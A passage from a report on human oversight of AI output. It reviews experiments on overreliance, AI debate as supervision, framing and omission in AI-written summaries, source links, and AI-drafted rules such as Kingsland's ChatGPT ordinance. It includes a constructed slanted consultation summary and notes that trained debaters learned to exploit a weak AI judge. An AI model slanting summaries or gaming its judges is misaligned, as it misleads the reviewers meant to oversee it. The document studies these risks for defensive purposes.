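The last figure implies that people got about 85% of the uncertain sentences right. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence led them to rely too much on the AI. The search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, presumably because people had to draw their own conclusions from them.

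As people became better at the task, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and assistance that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. An organisation that tests a screen on new reviewers may therefore need to test it again once they have experience.

There is less evidence about critiques. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment with CriticGPT, a model that looks for errors in another model's output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critique such as "the summary omits the June scan" is easy to check, so it should be more useful than a general warning. But a critic that finds something wrong with every summary will cause needless refusals.

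### Two arguments and twenty minutes of research

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple ways to help people judge a model's answers on subjects they know little about. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. When the researchers asked the model directly, it answered about three in four questions correctly.

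Participants gave their own answer first and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Half of them then read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Everyone could question the model before giving a final answer.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People questioning the model | 69% |
| People who read both arguments and then questioned the model | 73% |

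People who had read the arguments did better overall than those who hadn't, but not significantly. Only those who hadn't read them did significantly worse than the model alone.

A longer version of the paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reports that people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They were not correspondingly less accurate when the model was right. However, the arguments generally made people move less towards the model's answer, which was usually right, and their final Brier scores were slightly worse than those of people who had not read the arguments.

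Across both groups, people ended up right in 72 (37.5%) of the 192 conversations about questions the model had got wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation and didn't clearly contradict itself later. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it said, or did both. The remaining 12 included some where people were right by accident and some where they learned nothing useful. Spotting contradictions is a skill, but it will be less useful with a model whose mistakes are consistent.

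The main experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They estimated how likely each answer was, saw the model's answer and reasoning, and gave a new estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online before deciding. The researchers had told them that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on about 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also saw six research questions suggested by the model.

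The suggested questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% for people who received them and 74% for the others. When the model was wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who received the suggested questions moved just as far towards the model's wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards its right ones.

Poor suggestions may explain some of this. Experts examined the suggestions for the 12 questions the model had got wrong and thought only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among suggestions the model had marked "high priority", the figure was 55%.

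After their research, people in both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Failing to find a contradiction can be good evidence that a model's answer is right, but only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and research never wrongly contradicts a right answer. If the research exposes 60% of wrong answers, finding no contradiction raises the chance that the model is right to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 88%. If it exposes 10% of them, the chance rises to only 77%. Someone with no legal training who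 spends 20 minutes researching a question about hearsay may be closer to the 10% case but feel as confident as they would in the 60% case.

Confidence rose more when the model was right than when it was wrong, so the research was of some use. The experiment can't show exactly how much harm came from seeing the model's answer first, because no large group did the research without seeing it. Only ten people did the research that way, and their average accuracy was 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but another two scored only 50% and 58%.

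In a second wave, people earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose. Bonuses did work for Vasconcelos and colleagues, in mazes where a wall proved the AI wrong. A bonus can make people search harder for a mistake, but they still need the expertise to recognise it.

The models in these experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. A current model would probably suggest better research questions and write better counterarguments. It might also defend its remaining mistakes more convincingly.

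### Debates between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and respond to each other's arguments, and a judge decides which answer is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, with 68 people judging claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The AI systems had reference sources to cite, and the judges could ask them questions over three rounds.

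| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |

People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Debate also produced better Brier scores (0.231 against 0.335). Among sceptics, the advantage of debate was smaller and not significant.

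An adviser that is wrong half the time is much less reliable than most AI systems that organisations would use. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges reached the right answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If judges had responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would have been right more often than they were with debate. Debate therefore helps most when the AI would otherwise have given wrong advice, which is also when the two arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment helped most.

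*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with stronger debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single adviser. The difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance, and 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers.

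Combining several people's answers helped more. Carro and colleagues had groups vote after reading the debate and gave more weight to confident members, which raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people added nothing. An organisation might therefore do better to collect separate verdicts from several reviewers than to call a meeting.

Earlier research, as Carro and colleagues describe it, suggests when two-sided presentation works. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a source text that the judge could not. Without this difference in information, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly. In another experiment, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

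A caseworker who reviews a summary of a 200-page file without time to read the file itself is in a similar position to judges who can't see the source text. Two models debating the summary can quote from the file. Debate is less promising for judging whether a housing rule is fair, because the models may have no relevant facts that the official lacks.

In the experiments by Rahman et al. and Carro et al., both debaters were the same model, so neither experiment shows what happens when one debater is more capable. A strong model defending a faulty proposal might beat a weak critic through skill alone.

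Recchia and colleagues argue that a judge should ideally have no prior opinion and not know which answer the AI prefers. The evidence on prior opinions is mixed. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate's advantage over a single adviser was 20 points among the least confident judges and 7 points among the most confident. Carro and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction that could be due to chance. On an approval screen, the reviewer normally knows which option the AI prefers because the AI proposed it. A designer could present two options with an argument for each and reveal the AI's choice afterwards, though this would be harder for a request to send a particular file.

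### The case for stronger versions

Supporters of debate can reply that Recchia and colleagues tested very weak forms of help. Participants saw either one argument for each side, with no rebuttals, or a list of mostly unhelpful questions. The researchers agree that their results provide little evidence about how promising AI-assisted supervision is in general. They did not test debates with several rounds, and they expect that confirmation bias might be weaker among experts or on questions that are easier to check.

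Developers can also train models to debate. According to Carro and colleagues, one group found that having a model debate itself during training made judges more accurate. In another experiment, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Reviewers have the same kind of weaknesses, so training a model to persuade them could make its faulty proposals more convincing.

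The main disagreement is about whether the truth has an advantage in an argument. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that it doesn't when AI judges discuss debates among themselves. In panels of three judges running on the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, so right answers may need independent judges as well as good arguments to win.

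Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which such a method helped people more than simply seeing a leading model's preferred answer. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues don't provide such evidence, because their single advisers argued for assigned answers.

Stronger versions will also have to be worth the time they take. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes. In the earlier example, where approving a summary without reading it loses an average of 30 minutes, an 11-minute debate would be worth holding only if it revealed more than 37% of the faults.

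## How AI-written summaries change what readers conclude

Checking a proposal against its sources takes time, so many reviewers will read only an AI's summary of the evidence. Such a summary can mislead them even if it contains no invented facts.

### From 400 responses to three sentences

Suppose the housing office consults the public on its draft rule, under which applicants who miss two appointments lose their place on the waiting list. It receives 400 responses. Of these, 248 support the rule, but 150 of the supporters want it only if staff send a reminder before each appointment. Twelve supporters complain that some applicants abuse the list. Of 36 disabled respondents, 31 oppose the rule because illness often makes them miss appointments. A legal clinic warns that the rule may break equality law. The office itself estimates from a pilot in one district that waits could fall by up to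 three weeks. A model then writes this for the official who has to sign the rule:

> Respondents welcomed the proposed rule. A clear majority (62%) supported it, and it should cut waiting times by three weeks and curb abuse of the list. Some respondents raised concerns about implementation.

| Change to the evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Selection | Abuse of the list appears as a main benefit, though only 12 of 400 people mentioned it |
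| Omission | The legal warning and the objections of disabled applicants are missing |
| Order | Support comes first and opposition last |
| Emphasis | Supporters get a percentage, while opponents are "some respondents" |
| Tone | "Welcomed" suggests enthusiasm, though most supporters wanted a change |
| Lost qualifications | "Up to three weeks" in one district becomes "three weeks", and conditional support becomes support |

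The 62% figure is correct, but only 98 of the 400 respondents (24.5%) supported the rule as drafted. An official who read the 24.5% figure instead might well send the rule back.

Omissions are especially hard to catch because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, missing information leaves no text to inspect. The official can look up the 62%, but no sentence in the summary would lead them to the omitted legal warning. An agent's summary of its own actions can also leave out information in this way.

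Models may also be more likely to leave out the views of small groups. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time. Every model was worse at representing people who thought they held a minority view than at representing everyone else.

Adding more percentages to a summary would not necessarily help readers. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 144 people saw simulated online discussions with AI summaries. People conformed more to the majority when they were shown the share of commenters who agreed. An official who sees "62% for, 38% against" may likewise side with the majority, even if the minority includes a legal clinic with the most important objection.

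### The disease problem

Wording can change a decision even when two descriptions contain the same facts. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes described by the number of lives saved, while another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described by the number of deaths.

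| Description | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so the certain outcome is the same in both rows. The gamble is also the same. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by proposing that people tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses.

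A reasonable person could prefer either to save 200 people for certain or to try to save everyone, so the error appears only when the two groups are compared. Rewording the description without changing the facts should not move 50% of people from one programme to the other. Part of the effect may come from incomplete wording. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so some readers may take it to mean "at least 200". Giving both numbers would remove that ambiguity and make it harder to think only of gains or only of losses.

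"80% correct" and "20% wrong" are equivalent descriptions of an AI, but equivalent descriptions are harder to write than they look. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan et al., 2026) presents "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as two framings of the same data. These are different facts, because a patient can improve and also have side effects, and a physician could reasonably respond to them differently.

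### How often models change the tone of a text

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured a looser kind of framing, in which a summary changes the overall sentiment of the original text. When language models summarised texts such as product reviews, the sentiment changed in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models.

A July 2025 version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reports a lower average of 21.86% for four models, which summarized 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any difference between the two labels counted as a change. The rates ranged from 14.5% to 34.5%, depending on the model and the type of text.

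Most of these changes were to or from neutral, so they depend on where GPT-4o-mini sets the boundary between neutral and positive or negative. The rest were reversals between positive and negative, which occurred in less than 1% of the interview summaries and in 1.6% to 4.0% of the review summaries.

A summary is not always worse when its sentiment label differs from the original review's. One customer praised a tablet at first, later complained about its storage, and finally returned it. The review was labeled neutral and the summary negative, but negative seems a fair description of the customer's final opinion. The models tested were also small or old (the best known was GPT-3.5-turbo), so current models could change the label at quite different rates.

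Alessa and colleagues also tested the effect on readers by having 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them, as UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers call this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 62%.

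For this test, the researchers deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the July version, only about 2% of review summaries changed from negative to positive. The test therefore shows that a badly distorted summary can have a large effect, but it does not show the effect of an ordinary one.

### How slanted summaries move opinions

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the 12 results on each page described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Some people also saw a summary of about 100 words by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Everyone then answered questions on six-point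 scales.

| Shift towards the summary's position, compared with no summary | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Intention to use or support it | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Support for related policies | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

Only the summaries about harms significantly changed support for policies. However, the effects of the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that summaries about harms are more persuasive.

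The summaries contained no facts beyond those in the search results, and people could read all the results on the same page. Slanted summaries still had an effect, even with balanced evidence in view. However, people could not click through to full articles and had no decision to make.

Xu and colleagues measured people's opinions, but not whether those opinions were accurate. Raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria, so people who became warier of it may have formed a more accurate view, while those who became more favorable may have formed a less accurate one. The researchers also slanted the summaries on purpose, so the results don't show how often AI summaries are slanted in practice.

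The position of a summary also affects its influence. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but made no significant difference to policy support. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products after reading either an AI summary and then four customer reviews, or the reviews and then the summary. The summary had much more influence when it came first. The reviews had about the same influence in either position and could overturn an impression left by the summary.

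People were not good at noticing this influence. The summary moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6%. Officials are therefore unlikely to report reliably whether a summary swayed them.

### When a changed decision is a better one

Cheng and colleagues used 363 sample questions from the US medical licensing examination, so they could tell better decisions from worse ones. They collected 939 answers from 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each person answered a question, read an analysis of it by one of eight AI models and could then change the answer.

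People changed 27.58% of their answers, averaged across the models. The figures for each model show what kinds of change these were.

| Change after reading the analysis | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 17.3% |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 7.5% |
| Right to wrong | 2.8% |

The analyses led readers to correct about six wrong answers for every right one they abandoned, and overall accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. A model has to change some readers' minds to be useful, even though doing so risks misleading others.

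The 27.58% figure also doesn't measure the effect of wording, because no group read the same facts in different words. People read a whole analysis, with medical facts and often the correct answer, so much of the change probably came from what they learned.

There are some hints that presentation mattered. When an analysis reached the right answer, 5.6% of the people who had already chosen that answer abandoned it. One participant gave up a correct answer about a patient who reported hearing well, because the AI had mentioned that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. The remark could be true and still deserve little weight, so the problem there is one of emphasis. But some people may have changed their answers because they misread the analysis or had second thoughts.

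Cheng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wording by simulating the readers. They had the eight models write up the same facts, then had another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, read each text once using Bayesian reasoning and once imitating human biases. The two simulated readers disagreed on 1.1% of questions when GPT-5.1 had written the text and on 14.6% when the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had.

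This is weak evidence about people, because a model told to imitate biases may not make the mistakes people make. The texts may also have contained different facts. Even the Bayesian reader's accuracy varied from 75% to 94% depending on which model wrote the text, which suggests that the weaker models lost or garbled some of the information.

### Links to the source

Telling a model to be neutral, the simplest remedy, had little effect in the July version of Alessa and colleagues' work. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B not to omit anything or alter the sentiment, its rate of framing changes rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews and fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews.

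Other remedies change what the reviewer sees. Researchers have tested how links to the source and access to the original affect accuracy. Lists of omissions and pairs of opposing summaries are mostly still proposals.

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested links between phrases in a summary and the matching passages in its source. Twenty people answered questions about patients' medical notes, each of which came with a summary by GPT-4. For half of the questions, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note.

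| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summary contains errors | 70% | 12.5% |
| Correct answers, experts had verified the summary | 90% | 75% |
| Average time, summary contains errors | 1.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

The improvement on verified summaries could be due to chance, but the improvement on faulty ones is very large. The questions were deliberately tricky and required people to notice where the summary and the note disagreed. People without links were no less confident than those with them, even though they got most answers wrong.

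The notes were only about 300 words long, yet 12 of 159 links were incorrect and another 18 were slightly off. A 200-page file would give a model more chances to link to the wrong passage, and a wrong link could do harm if reviewers take its presence as proof. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) argues that displayed citations can make physicians rely on advice even when it is wrong, but its experiment had no comparison group without citations.

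Links from the summary also cannot show readers what it omits, since no phrase links to the legal clinic's warning. Kambhamettu and colleagues' software partly addresses this by letting readers press a key to highlight every source passage the summary covers, which leaves the omissions unhighlighted. The study did not test this feature separately, and with a summary of 400 responses, nearly all of the source text would remain unhighlighted.

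### The original text

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked details that an AI had extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI-written explanation. The approval rates below are derived from the paper's accuracy and acceptance figures.

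| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| False approval rate | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct approval rate | 91% | 84% | 98% |

Discrimination (d′) was similar in all three groups, at roughly 1.8 to 2.0. The explanation mainly made people more willing to approve, so they missed most of the errors. On details that were themselves lists or short summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanation. Their accuracy with the three paragraphs was in between, perhaps because short extracts leave out important information.

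These results describe people who consulted the original. Irons and colleagues excluded responses about any article that a participant in the first group had not opened. A busy official may not read 400 consultation responses, even if an approval screen shows them next to a summary. Wang and colleagues' results suggest showing some original responses before the summary, although a small sample would also be selective.

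### Lists of omissions and opposing summaries

A screen could state what a summary leaves out, for example "This summary does not cover one legal objection or the conditions that 150 supporters attached." *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that suggests possible omissions in AI summaries of hospital records by looking for sentences in the records that a clinician would probably have included but the summary does not cover. It learns what to include from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. A similar system for consultations would learn from earlier officials' summaries, so if those officials usually ignored disabled applicants' objections, it would not list those objections as missing.

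Karkehabadi and colleagues instead test one fact at a time. They replace the fact in the source with an alternative and measure how much the model's likelihood for the existing summary drops. If it hardly drops, the summary probably does not depend on that fact. This method could check whether a summary covers the legal warning, but only if somebody already knows the warning is important.

Listing what a summary omitted may not improve the official's decision. A long list would give the official nearly as much to read as the original, and a model that overlooked the warning when writing the summary might overlook it again when listing omissions. The office could make a second oversight less likely by choosing some headings in advance, such as legal objections, conditions attached to support and the groups most affected, and requiring an entry under each.

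Another proposal is to have one model summarise the consultation for someone who wants to sign the rule and another for someone who wants to reject it. Both summaries would be slanted, but the official would know to check any fact that appears in only one of them. The closest evidence is from experiments on arguments rather than summaries. Irons and colleagues cite experiments in which giving people the case for and against a claim reduced overreliance on AI without eliminating it.

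Two summaries of equal length could also make a lopsided consultation look evenly divided. According to Wang and colleagues, Govers and colleagues found that even ordinary AI summaries made people see polarised discussions as balanced. Putting the same counts (98 in favour, 150 in favour with reminders, 152 against) at the top of both summaries might prevent this. The order of the summaries would still matter, because every official has to read one first.

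## Presenting the expected effects of an AI-drafted rule

A fair summary of a consultation can help an official learn what people think of a rule. The official also has to judge what the rule would change and how much good or harm it would do, sometimes using a document that an AI wrote in minutes.

### Drafting rules with Gemini and ChatGPT

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation attended a demonstration of how to write regulations with Google's Gemini. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the presenter took a topic from the audience, typed in keywords and got something resembling a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a regulation it plans to make or change. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people have to obey. If so, a reviewer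 with only that document would have seen arguments for the regulation but not its wording.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted staff to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department did not answer ProPublica's questions, so the only account of how staff would review the drafts comes from people at the demonstration. They recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing and that staff would do the rest and deal with any invented text. One employee took this to mean their job would be proofreading. Proofreading can catch a wrong citation but is unlikely to reveal a missing exemption or an exaggerated benefit.

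In March 2026, the city council of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, passed an AI-drafted ordinance on data centers 3-0. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) draws on 1,974 ChatGPT sessions that the city manager, Lee Spell, gave to a reporter. In December 2025, Spell had found data center rules in a proposal from another Georgia county and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland, which took under a minute. Before the vote, one council member called the ordinance "really good work" and said they didn't know who had put it together.

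The ordinance allowed large data centers only in light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, according to *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (Hampton, 2026). The city also held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that this one may not have needed it. In May, the city said the ordinance needed more work, and Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight" (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026). *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the council later rescinded the ordinance.

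AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) reports that council members had the text of the ordinance, but nobody told them before the vote that ChatGPT had written most of it. Spell says that people review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. Some of his ChatGPT sessions lasted only about three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. The session lengths don't show how long anyone spent reading the drafts afterwards, and more than two months passed between the first draft of the data center ordinance and the vote.

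Knowing who wrote the ordinance might have made council members more suspicious, but it would not have shown them where the faults were. A note beside "heavy industrial" saying that the city has no such district would have pointed out one of them. Spell also used ChatGPT for an ordinance on water backflow, with a $25 annual fee that the city's water superintendent said should have been a one-time charge. Showing the cost over ten years, $250 instead of $25, would make the difference easier to notice than the word "annual" does.

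### How much a bigger effect counts

Readers may give too little weight to the size of a rule's effects, even when a document states them correctly. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested this with 191 US federal employees in 22 agencies, mostly senior people whose work involved evidence about government programmes. The employees read short descriptions of hypothetical programmes, such as a service for people with Alzheimer's disease, and chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one, from a list running from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

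The descriptions varied in how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether the reported result was the final outcome or a step towards it. Toma and Bell combined these into one measure, person-years of impact. Suppose a programme shows 1 million people an advertisement for a health group, which causes 10% of them to click. One in 100 of those who click then joins the group because of the programme, and the effect lasts a year. The impact is 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years. The best version of each programme had 1,000 times as much impact as the worst.

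Elasticity is the percentage by which a valuation rises when impact rises by 1%. It would be 1 if people valued programmes in proportion to their impact, but for the policymakers it was 0.33. On the logarithmic scale Toma and Bell used, this means that doubling the impact raises the valuation by about 26%, and multiplying it by 1,000 raises the valuation only about tenfold. They describe the result as a 33% rise in value when impact doubles, but that applies a figure for small changes to a large one.

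Toma and Bell tested two decision aids. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", showed the yearly cost per person affected next to each total cost on the list. They then repeated the experiment with 500 members of the US public, who also saw a screen that combined the two aids. The table gives each elasticity and the multiple it implies for the amount people would pay if a programme had ten times the impact.

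| | Policymakers: elasticity | Policymakers: ten times the impact | Public: elasticity | Public: ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One programme, no aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times the value | 0.21 | 1.6 times the value |
| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times | 0.46 | 2.9 times |
| Yearly cost per person | 0.53 | 3.4 times | 0.38 | 2.4 times |
| Both aids | not tested | not tested | 0.60 | 4.0 times |

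The combined estimate of the gain from the two aids was 0.20 for policymakers and 0.21 for the public. Policymakers started higher, but that difference could be due to chance. The multiples for the side-by-side screen are rough because people who used it noticed which version was better but paid less attention to how much better it was.

Among policymakers, the aids mainly lowered valuations of weak programmes and left valuations of the strongest about the same. An organisation that adopts either aid should therefore expect reviewers to become less generous towards rules that achieve little, without becoming more enthusiastic about good ones. People who had already used an aid were no more sensitive to impact on later screens without it, so one training session with a calculator cannot replace showing the figure with every proposal.

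### Why the aids help

Toma and Bell's explanation is that people find it hard to turn facts about impact into a value. They start from a rough idea of what such a programme is worth and move only part of the way towards what the evidence implies:

perceived impact = λ × actual impact + (1 − λ) × prior expectation

Lambda (λ) is the weight a person gives the evidence, from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.5, someone who expected a programme to have 100 person-years and reads that it has 1,000 will treat it as if it had 550. Lambda falls as the judgment gets harder, and the aids should raise it by making the judgment easier.

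Low elasticity could also reflect preferences. An official may want the credit for launching a programme however many people it helps, and a budget may not cover ten times the price. But preferences alone can't explain why the calculator changed people's valuations, because it used only numbers already on the screen. Toma and Bell also asked another 250 members of the public how valuations should change when impact rises tenfold. Respondents typically said valuations should also rise tenfold, and they expected other people's to rise ninefold, but the elasticity of 0.21 implies a 1.6-fold rise.

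Policymakers who were more confident in their answers responded more to impact, as did those judging programmes in their own field. Among the public, people who were good with numbers also responded more to impact, but confidence made no difference. Policymakers who took longer to answer were no more sensitive to impact than the others, so asking officials to take more time may not help.

The evidence for the side-by-side screen is harder to interpret. Someone who saw a weak programme next to a much stronger version had more information than someone who saw the weak one alone, so the comparison did not hold the evidence constant. The test of the calculator came much closer to doing so, because the calculator only did arithmetic for the reader.

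Older research also supports comparison. Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which people judge options together, from separate evaluation, in which they judge them one at a time. Toma and Bell cite work by Hsee and others in which joint evaluation made people give more weight to features that are hard to judge alone. For example, most readers can't say whether two years is a long time for an effect to last until they see another programme whose effect lasts three weeks.

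### Choosing what to divide by

Large totals are hard to compare for a similar reason. Toma and Bell cite experiments by Boyce-Jacino and colleagues, published in PNAS, and by Saiewitz and Piercey, in which members of the public distinguished amounts of federal spending better after the researchers converted totals into figures per head. In a country of 340 million people, $34 billion and $340 billion both sound enormous, but they come to $100 and $1,000 per person, amounts familiar from household bills.

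The conversion can also make an expensive programme look cheap. A $3.4 million programme costs one cent per resident, but if it helps only 100 people, it costs $34,000 for each of them. Both figures are correct, so a model instructed to argue for a rule could use whichever looks better. The organisation should therefore decide in advance what to divide by. The number of people whose situation changes is usually the better choice for judging whether a rule is worth its cost.

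The number of people who benefit from a rule can be far smaller than the number it covers. In Toma and Bell's public sample, people valued a programme about twice as much when it reached ten times as many people, but only about 1.2 times as much when ten times as many of those it reached benefited. The policymakers responded weakly to both increases and showed no such gap. A sentence such as "the rule covers 4,000 applicants" may therefore impress the public more than it should. The calculator made the public more sensitive to the number who benefited, while the side-by-side screen made them more sensitive to the number reached, which may be why the two worked better together.

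### Two versions of the housing rule

Suppose the housing office is considering two versions of its rule on missed appointments. Version A is the original draft, and version B adds a reminder before each appointment. The figures are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants covered | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Applicants who start attending because of the rule | 5% (200) | 15% (600) |
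| How long the effect lasts | 1 year | 2 years |
| Impact | 200 person-years | 1,200 person-years |
| Total cost | $70,000 | $120,000 |
| Yearly cost per person affected | $350 | $100 |

An official who sees only the number of applicants covered and the total cost would probably prefer A, which covers the same people for $50,000 less, but the last row makes A look worse.

Suppose the official thinks B is worth $150,000. B has six times the impact of A, so valuing them in proportion to impact would make A worth $25,000. With the policymakers' elasticity of 0.33, the official would value A at about $83,000 and approve it if it were the only version offered. With the calculator's elasticity of 0.53, the official would value A at about $58,000, which is less than it costs, and would reject it.

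### Sensitivity to impact is not accuracy

A reviewer can respond more strongly to impact and still reach the wrong verdict. For example, a reviewer who values every programme at ten times its worth has a perfect elasticity of 1 but will approve many bad programmes. Toma and Bell's experiments can't give a false or correct approval rate, because their programmes had no right price and there was no standard for judging which ones were faulty.

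The measure of impact can also leave out the most important effect. A third version of the housing rule might remove applicants after a single missed appointment and produce 2,400 person-years of better attendance for $60,000. At $25 per person-year, it would cost the least of the three. But it would also remove many more people from the list, and the calculation does not count those removals.

The experiments also did not use AI-drafted rules. Researchers wrote the programme descriptions and told participants to assume that each programme would work exactly as described. A reviewer can't assume that about effects a model has estimated. If an estimate is wrong, an aid that makes people respond more strongly to it will also give the error more influence. Toma and Bell warn that the aids are only as good as the figures in them. In Kingsland, better impact figures would not have helped with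 the missing hearing or the nonexistent zone, because neither fault concerned the size of an effect.

### What to show with the draft

A reviewer therefore needs several kinds of information about a rule change, and the support for them is uneven.

| What the reviewer sees | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Old text beside new text | Drafting custom and common sense |
| Who gains and who loses | Legal and administrative practice; experiments support counts for some calculations |
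| Size of the effect | Toma and Bell's experiments, for comparisons and cost per person |
| Uncertainty of the effect | Reasoning; their experiments left it out |
| Alternatives, including no change | Their experiments, for comparing two versions; reasoning, for including no change |
| Marks on unsupported claims | Experiments with sources for factual answers and summaries, not with rules |

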